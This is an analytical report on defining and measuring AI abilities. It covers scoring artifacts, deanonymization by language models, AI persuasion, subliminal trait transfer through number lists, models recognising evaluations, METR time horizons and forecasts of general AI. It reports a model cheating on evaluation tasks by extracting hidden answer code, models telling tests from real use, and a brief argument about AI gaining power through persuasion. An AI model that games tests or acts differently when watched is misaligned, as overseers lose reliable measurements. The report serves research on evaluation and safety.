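Each model makes one fewer mistake per answer than the one before, but the share of exact answers barely rises at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the jump. The weakest model would probably get none of 100 questions right, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't add at all.

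Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits instead of by exact answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they added more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified.

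One reply is that a smoother score may no longer measure the ability. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. Suppose there are four options and each is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model has half the error, although neither has learned anything about the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a similar comparison to argue that the Brier score can improve smoothly while the ability to pick the right answer does not.

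The same paper found that some abilities appear when a model's average error in predicting text falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when the abilities are scored continuously. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also argues that jumps on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, remain after the metric is changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in continuous measures of a model's vocabulary and word length. But those changes happened while small models were being trained, so they don't show that abilities jump as models get larger.

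Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about arithmetic, because the jump disappeared when they rescored the same answers. They didn't show that every jump has this cause, and they never denied that large models can add. The better scoring rule depends on the purpose. A shop should score only exact answers because it needs the exact total. A researcher watching for an ability to develop should count wrong digits, since a model that already gets half the digits right scores only 3% when the whole answer has to be correct.

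### Working out who wrote a text

Early research on privacy and language models concentrated on memorisation, the risk that a model would repeat personal information from its training data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked instead what a model could infer about a person from a text they had written. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

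Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled personal details such as age, income and location by hand. GPT-4 was given only the comments, while the human labellers could also see the forum names and search the web. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels they were reasonably sure of. After software removed explicit mentions of places, its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%.

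The team checked whether the model had memorised the comments and found that it had memorised only a few common links and quotations. The labels are a bigger weakness, because the researchers inferred them too. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have made some of the same mistakes as the model.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. People who publish their real names are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues also think that a skilled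 investigator could use the same clues, so the main change is the cost, which was $1 to $4 per profile.

By November 2026, models could often name the author of a text without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* on 15,136 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. One of the team had helped run the conference and had permission to study the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 saw one review at a time and named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

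The conference had never published the reviews or said who wrote them, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The grading accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, but the figure was still 50% under exact matching. The model did need to have encountered the reviewer elsewhere. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown.

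Subject matter explains part of the success at identifying who wrote a paper. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had to name two researchers working on each paper's topic. It named an author for 12% of the papers when it saw five keywords, and for 53% when it saw the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it named an author for 76%. The higher rate with the full text could come from writing style or technical detail.

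### Persuading people

Many studies of AI persuasion have compared a message written by a model with one written by a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined such studies and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But comparing single messages doesn't measure how well a model answers objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments with 76,977 people and found that GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

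Some comparisons of AI systems with people have been unfair. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots beat a human advocate, though participants could talk to the chatbots but only watch the advocate in a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and humans changed people's opinions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters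 did.

The AI systems also wrote much faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Somebody who defines persuasive skill as choosing good arguments would consider the two equally skilled, but a political campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbots down.

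Ratings of agreement can also fail to predict what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of only 0.05, though with so few versions a moderate correlation is still possible. In the second experiment, which tested eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes most but produced the fewest extra signatures.

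The results came from participants' own opinions and signatures, so memorisation and lenient grading are not serious worries here. The main doubt is how far the results apply outside the study, since the researchers paid British adults to hold these conversations, and most people can simply close a chat window. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also notes that earlier studies mostly covered public policy and used American and British samples.

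### Tests of emotional understanding

According to *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, developers of narrow emotion-recognition systems usually tested them on the task they were built for, such as naming the emotion on a face. General-purpose language models were not built for a single task, so psychologists gave them tests designed for people. In one of these tests, a person might read about an employee whose manager has praised somebody else for the employee's idea, then judge which response would work best.

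*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about judging social situations.

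The study by Schlegel and colleagues is the weakest case for a newly discovered ability. The tests were standard, so the models' training data may have included some of the questions or discussions of them. The human average came from the original studies of each test, so the people and the models took the tests under different conditions. Schlegel and colleagues also had GPT-4 write new questions, which they gave to people. This gives some evidence of GPT-4's skill at writing tests, but it doesn't show how the models would do on questions they had never seen.

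Even if every question were new, the tests would still have been designed for people. A person who knows how to calm an angry colleague can probably do it at least some of the time, so knowledge is a reasonable measure of skill in people. A model may have been trained on a huge amount of advice and still fail to notice that a user is upset. The scores are good evidence that the models have a lot of knowledge about emotions, but testing their emotional skill would require conversations with people who are actually upset.

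### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A developer who wants to keep a trait out of a model can search its training data for signs of that trait. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can get past such a search, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, its answer is "cat" more often than before this training.

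The scoring leaves little room for generous interpretation, because the experimenters count how often the animal's name appears in 5,000 answers. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The addition that best passed on a preference for eagles was eight times larger than the one that best passed on a preference for cats. When the researchers trained the whole network instead, the effect disappeared.

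The instruction at the start of the test mattered just as much. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, up from 9% before training. Without that instruction, it named them in 13%.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, which fairly describes their results on openly available models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it trains customers' versions, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA was used. Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, it could still cause problems because developers often use LoRA. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried to trace the effect to particular pieces of the training data and concluded that this doesn't reliably filter it out.

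A narrow test can also understate the effect. Cloud and colleagues used one size of LoRA addition in their open model and found that preferences for four animals passed from teacher to student. Nief and colleagues found that several more did with larger additions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's, which an experimenter who tests only for the original trait would miss.

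### Recognising a test

Anyone who relies on a benchmark assumes that the system behaves in the test much as it would in ordinary use. In 2024 Anthropic reported that during a retrieval task, Claude 3 Opus remarked that someone might have inserted a passage to check whether it was paying attention. The task measured whether the model could find information, so its score didn't record the remark.

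In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. On transcripts of AI agents at work, the top score was 0.95.

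Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, mostly newer ones, and got scores from 0.76 to 0.89. They also found two faults in the method. First, the real conversations involved several AI models, and every judging model rated those with Claude the most natural. Which AI took part accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, although it has nothing to do with whether a conversation is a test. Second, Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions to suit GPT-4.1. Choosing questions separately for each model raised some scores by up to 0.08, so the original method had underrated some models.

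These results may still overstate how well models recognise tests. Many of the tests are public, so a model may have memorised the questions, which wouldn't help it recognise a new private test. The real conversations came from public collections and may differ from ordinary private use. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never do so unprompted.

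*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the models' internal activity instead of asking them. In all six models, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the models use it. The classifier may also have relied on stylistic differences between the two sets of prompts. Pfungst solved a similar problem with Clever Hans by removing the cues one at a time, and testers could do the same with the features that make a prompt look like a test.

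### New abilities and neglected ones

Researchers can tell a new ability from a neglected one by giving the new test to old models. Staab and colleagues found that even the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) inferred 51% of personal details correctly, compared with 66% for the largest. Smaller models therefore had much of this ability already, and privacy researchers had missed it because they were looking for memorised data. The ability to name an author from one text has improved faster. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 17% of recent Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months later, identified 31%.

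Larger models are also more persuasive, but the increase is gradual. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to a model's effect on opinions. An 8-billion-parameter model already moved opinions by about 6 points, and by about 9 after the researchers added a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. Larger models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025).

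| Ability | Main reason that standard tests missed it |
|---|---|
| Learning from examples in the prompt | New in larger models |
| Solving problems by writing out the reasoning | Included, but testers asked for the answer at once |
| Inferring personal details | Excluded, because privacy research looked for memorised data |
| Naming an author from one text | Excluded for the same reason, and largely new in recent models |
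| Persuading people to act | Included, but researchers measured opinions |
| Answering questions about emotions | Included, but untested in general-purpose models |
| Passing on traits through unrelated data | Excluded, because data checks looked for visible signs of the trait |
| Recognising a test | Excluded, because scores recorded only the answers; also growing with model size |

Some of these entries are debatable. Subliminal learning is a side effect of training more than something a model can do, so a definition of intelligence could reasonably leave it out, though a developer would still need to test for it. A definition that covered only reasoning and knowledge would exclude persuasion, but researchers who worried about AI's political influence already cared about what people did. They had measured opinions instead because opinions are easier to collect.

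## How does the choice of definition change forecasts of AI?

Anyone who predicts when AI will reach human level first has to decide what counts as human level. In surveys of AI researchers, a small change in wording has moved the expected date by about seventy years.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A question about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply, received 774 answers. In both cases, respondents were told to judge what would be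 feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the date forecast for every job should be no later than the date for every task. The gap between the two dates also appeared in the 2022 survey and in the first survey of the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes that first survey, which 352 researchers answered.

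| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and picturing a surgeon at work may have reminded people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have predicted when employers would use the machines, although the question told them not to. In that case, one date is a forecast of what machines can do and the other is a forecast of what happens in the economy.

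The format of the question, which is separate from the definition, also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For the question about machines doing every task, the first method put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines these two answers, and Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate.

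Forecasts for single tasks were no more reliable. Respondents thought it would take 27 years, until 2050, before AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is three years after the date they gave for AI being able to do every task. The two dates might just be compatible, since hardly any human workers can solve such problems either. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, within three years of the survey.

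*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a third definition. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. Machines could meet this definition even if they failed at the hardest tasks, up to nearly a tenth of the total, and no matter how much they cost. The human standard is fixed at 2019, so it doesn't rise as workers get better at their jobs. Someone who expects a few tasks to take decades to automate should give a much earlier date under this definition than under either of the others.

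### An Atari game as a condition for general AI

Survey questions can stay vague because nobody has to settle them. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, needs conditions that an outsider can check. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI has four. A single system has to

- pass a form of the Turing test;
- solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
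- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls.

The researcher Andy Matuschak thought GPT-4 was close to meeting the conditions, and that a specially trained version could meet the first three. The game was the obstacle, because the model was far too slow to play in real time. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick judged in February 2026 that the game was the only condition still unmet.

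The forecast had therefore become largely about one game. It also depended on whether anyone would teach a general model to play it and publish the result, which few companies have much reason to do. The condition is still reasonable, because learning an unfamiliar game from limited practice is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and none of the other three conditions tests it.

During 2026 the estimate for weakly general AI moved from June 2028 to September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The estimate for "general AI", which has harder conditions, was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Both estimates were already at these dates in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

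On another Metaculus question, 357 people forecast how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and their median answer was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the estimated arrival of general AI. It would be odd for a superintelligent system to exist before a general one. Different people answered the questions, and adding two medians isn't strictly valid. But the odd result also shows that reading only the titles can mislead, since each date is a forecast of when a particular list of conditions will be met.

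### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

Many forecasters prefer to extend a trend, which requires a measure with no maximum score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides the best-known one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

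METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

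Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. An eight-hour horizon therefore describes a task's difficulty in human hours, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes. If b is 0.5, even the 80% horizon is only 30 minutes. A programmer who can test the result and try again may accept a 50% success rate, but a hospital that lets software act unsupervised might find 99% too low.

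Letting a model retry a task it failed doesn't always help. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest time horizons

The horizon has risen faster than informed people expected. In January 2026, when the record was about 5 hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that long.

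METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year.

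*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading models on 1 September. This figure is extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it is less reliable than a direct measurement.

Scoring rules can change the result even more than the success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

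The human times are uncertain too. METR's usual estimate leaves out people who failed a task, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it was. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. But if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

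Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model improving within this easier range would seem to advance very fast on METR's graph while gaining little ability.

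Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, for the same reason, nobody can tell whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". The time horizon is still useful to somebody who cares about hours of work, because hours are what they need to forecast.

### Work that is harder to check

Most of METR's original tasks were self-contained and had a clear goal that software could check. METR (2026) wrote in January that updating the tasks had shown how important it is to define which tasks the measure should cover. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

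The November update included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

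Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on office work that its own employees do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index.

Naam compares benchmark forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Both can be expressed as a horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading models in September, the ratios were 133 and 177, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

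Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, no model could have an 80% horizon. The low figures may therefore partly measure how employees choose and describe tasks. Still, companies want those tasks done, so a forecaster of office automation can't simply ignore them.

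If both horizons grow at the same rate, a 133-fold difference between them matters less for forecasts than its size suggests. It amounts to about seven doublings, which take about two years at 3.6 months each. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a working year, with 80% success.

| Starting point in September 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
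|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours, from benchmarks | 3.6 months | 2028 |
| 12 minutes, from OpenAI's internal work | 3.6 months | 2030 |
| 12 minutes, from OpenAI's internal work | 7 months | 2034 |

The rate of growth matters more than the starting point here, and the evidence about that rate conflicts. METR found similar trends in several fields, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months is a very short period for estimating a trend, but if the slower growth continues, forecasters who rely on checkable tasks will be wrong by much more than two years.

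### Four scales instead of one

Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both give each model a single number. This works badly for ranking people alongside models, because a single scale implies that whoever has more capability should score higher on every benchmark. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles but do little better than chance on very hard science questions, and many models do the opposite. A person would rank above such a model on the puzzles but below it on the science questions, so no single ranking can match both results.

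At the start of September 2026, a group of researchers published a version of the index with four scales. In simplified form, the expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The four θs are the abilities of a person or model, and each a is how much a benchmark depends on that ability. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. The researchers placed nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, on the same scales and extended recent trends to estimate when the best models would pass each group.

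| Scale | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all visual puzzles | Probably above average people; would pass experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath | Already above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, including the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists; would pass committees of experts in mid-2027 |
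| Older question answering | Tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | No forecast, because nobody had run most of these tests on recent models |

Depending on the scale, AI has either already overtaken experts or will in 2027. On GPQA Diamond, the skilled generalists scored 22%, which is worse than guessing, while the best model scored 94.6%. On a chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored only 43%. The researchers think these tests mainly reward remembering facts from across a whole field, so the models' lead is limited evidence of their ability to do science.

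The dates are also based on very little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Many sets of abilities fitted the data equally well, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They required experts to be rated at least as high as average people on every ability, and favored estimates in which each new model in a family was better than the last. The second assumption is usually true, but it may build some of the upward trend into the forecast.

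Even then, only six of ten runs of the calculation produced the dates in the table. The other four produced a second solution that fitted the scores equally well, in which models will soon pass every human group on agentic tasks but are still below the average person on puzzles. Choosing between the two solutions would require more scores from people, especially on long tasks, where there are only a handful of human measurements.

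The forecast that models will match experts on puzzles in spring 2027 may well prove too cautious. Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, one of the puzzle sets that define the fluid intelligence scale, to reach 96.5% before 2027, which would leave experts very little room to do better. Within days of the spring 2027 forecast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's results on the puzzles that define the scale would be a fairer check of the forecast, because ARC-AGI-3 isn't part of the scale and its human baseline doesn't come from experts.

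### Intelligence or power

The definition of intelligence affects forecasts of what machines would do to the world, as well as forecasts of their abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that people underestimate what a smarter machine could do because they equate intelligence with "book smarts". They think of a poor professor with a very high IQ and a rich executive with a lower one, and conclude that intelligence has limited value outside universities.

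Yudkowsky replied that the executive's social skills and enthusiasm also come from the brain. He thought people were comparing the wrong things, because the professor and the executive differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees don't run companies. A forecaster who accepts this argument should expect a much smarter machine to be better at negotiating, planning and persuading people, as well as at passing exams.

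The argument is convincing about people, but it doesn't show that one machine will have all these skills. Humans and chimpanzees differ in many abilities at once because of how they evolved. Developers train models mostly on tasks they can check, and METR's results suggest that judgement is improving from a much lower level than coding. Counting social skill as part of intelligence helps forecasters remember to look for it, but they still need separate evidence that it is improving.

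In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to human power, and people can limit how much power they give it.

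Suppose a model designs a promising vaccine in an afternoon. Somebody still has to make it, recruit volunteers and wait to see who falls ill. A forecast based on the model's ability would give the date of the design, but patients would care about when they could get the vaccine, which could be years later. Some respondents may have had delays like this in mind when they gave such late dates for the automation of every occupation.

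Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on timing. But their distinction doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who thought a sufficiently intelligent machine could gain power nobody meant to give it, for instance by persuading people to help. They disagree mainly about how much power skill can bring, and how much better than people a machine can become at skills such as persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

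The existing evidence doesn't settle whether AI could persuade people to harm themselves. The experiment in which AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters didn't test this, because the participants had little to lose by changing their minds.

METR had good reason to count Sol's cheating as failure, because it wanted to know whether the model could do the tasks as set. But someone worried about a machine gaining access nobody gave it would want to measure that behaviour, and a time horizon calculated by scoring it as zero would leave it out.

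## Can a broader definition or an open-ended search find what tests miss?

Researchers who worry that a definition of intelligence leaves something out can widen it, or they can search for abilities without defining intelligence first. A wider definition mostly gives people reasons to look in new places. Open-ended searches find unexpected abilities and weaknesses, but some of the findings are doubtful, including two that one research team chose to showcase.

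### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but the two philosophers think that nobody can turn it into a single number without arbitrary choices. Somebody would have to list the kinds of task, weight each one, and choose how to combine the results. If one reasonable method gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different score.

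Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems combine superhuman skills with mistakes that hardly anyone would make. An image classifier that recognises objects under a huge range of conditions may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics often treat such a mistake as proof that the system understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which would look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't fall for them. They also cite Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the altered images that fool classifiers contain consistent patterns that people can't see.

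They conclude that a system can fail bizarrely at a few tasks and still be generally intelligent, and that a high IQ score doesn't establish general intelligence. The point about IQ is convincing, because the correlation between puzzle scores and wider abilities comes from studies of humans. The point about failures needs a limit, because calling a failure a "blind spot" can become too easy an excuse. A hospital buying software to read X-rays needs to know how often the software makes bizarre mistakes, whatever they imply about its intelligence.

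Some comparisons still hold without a single correct scale. If one system beats another on every task, it wins however anyone weights the tasks.

### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues would stop judging systems by their intelligence. They think people who do so usually assume three things: that a system should do well on many kinds of task, that a fixed set of tasks can show this, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. They keep only the first, generality, which they define as a model's expected score on a task drawn at random from all the tasks of interest. In support, they show that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles poorly predict how they do on LMArena, a benchmark based on users' preferences.

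Somebody still has to decide how likely each task is to come up. Suppose a model scores 90% on coding and 30% on legal work. Its expected score is 78% for a user whose tasks are four-fifths coding and 42% for a user whose tasks are four-fifths legal. Each figure is more useful to that user than a universal score would be, but a task that nobody listed has no effect on either one.

Dhar and colleagues propose a second measure of generality, 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across levels of difficulty. It rewards systems that succeed reliably up to some level and then fail. But if one system solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another solves everything up to difficulty 4, the weaker system scores eight times as high, because its successes cover a smaller range. The measure may help identify erratic systems, but a buyer would also need to know how hard a task each one can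 do.

### Values and universal definitions

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that no definition of intelligence can be neutral. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because to call behaviour intelligent is both to describe it and to approve of it. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which behaviour is worth having.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss the coffee test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework, excludes physical tasks without explaining why, although making coffee is no harder to score than many mental tasks. In another proposed test, a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A machine could pass this test and fail the coffee test, so choosing between them means deciding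 what machines should be for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to take part in such choices.

They are right that values go into a definition, but values have much less to do with the result. Once people agree that making coffee counts, anybody can check whether the robot made it. A wider group would probably also notice more omissions. Carers, for instance, might add comforting a frightened patient, but no group can add an ability that none of its members has thought of.

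In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) looks for one definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and machines. He judges the candidates by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A scientific concept should resemble the everyday one it replaces, be exact, lead to further discoveries and be simple. Defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would not resemble the everyday concept. After comparing six definitions, Chen favours the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

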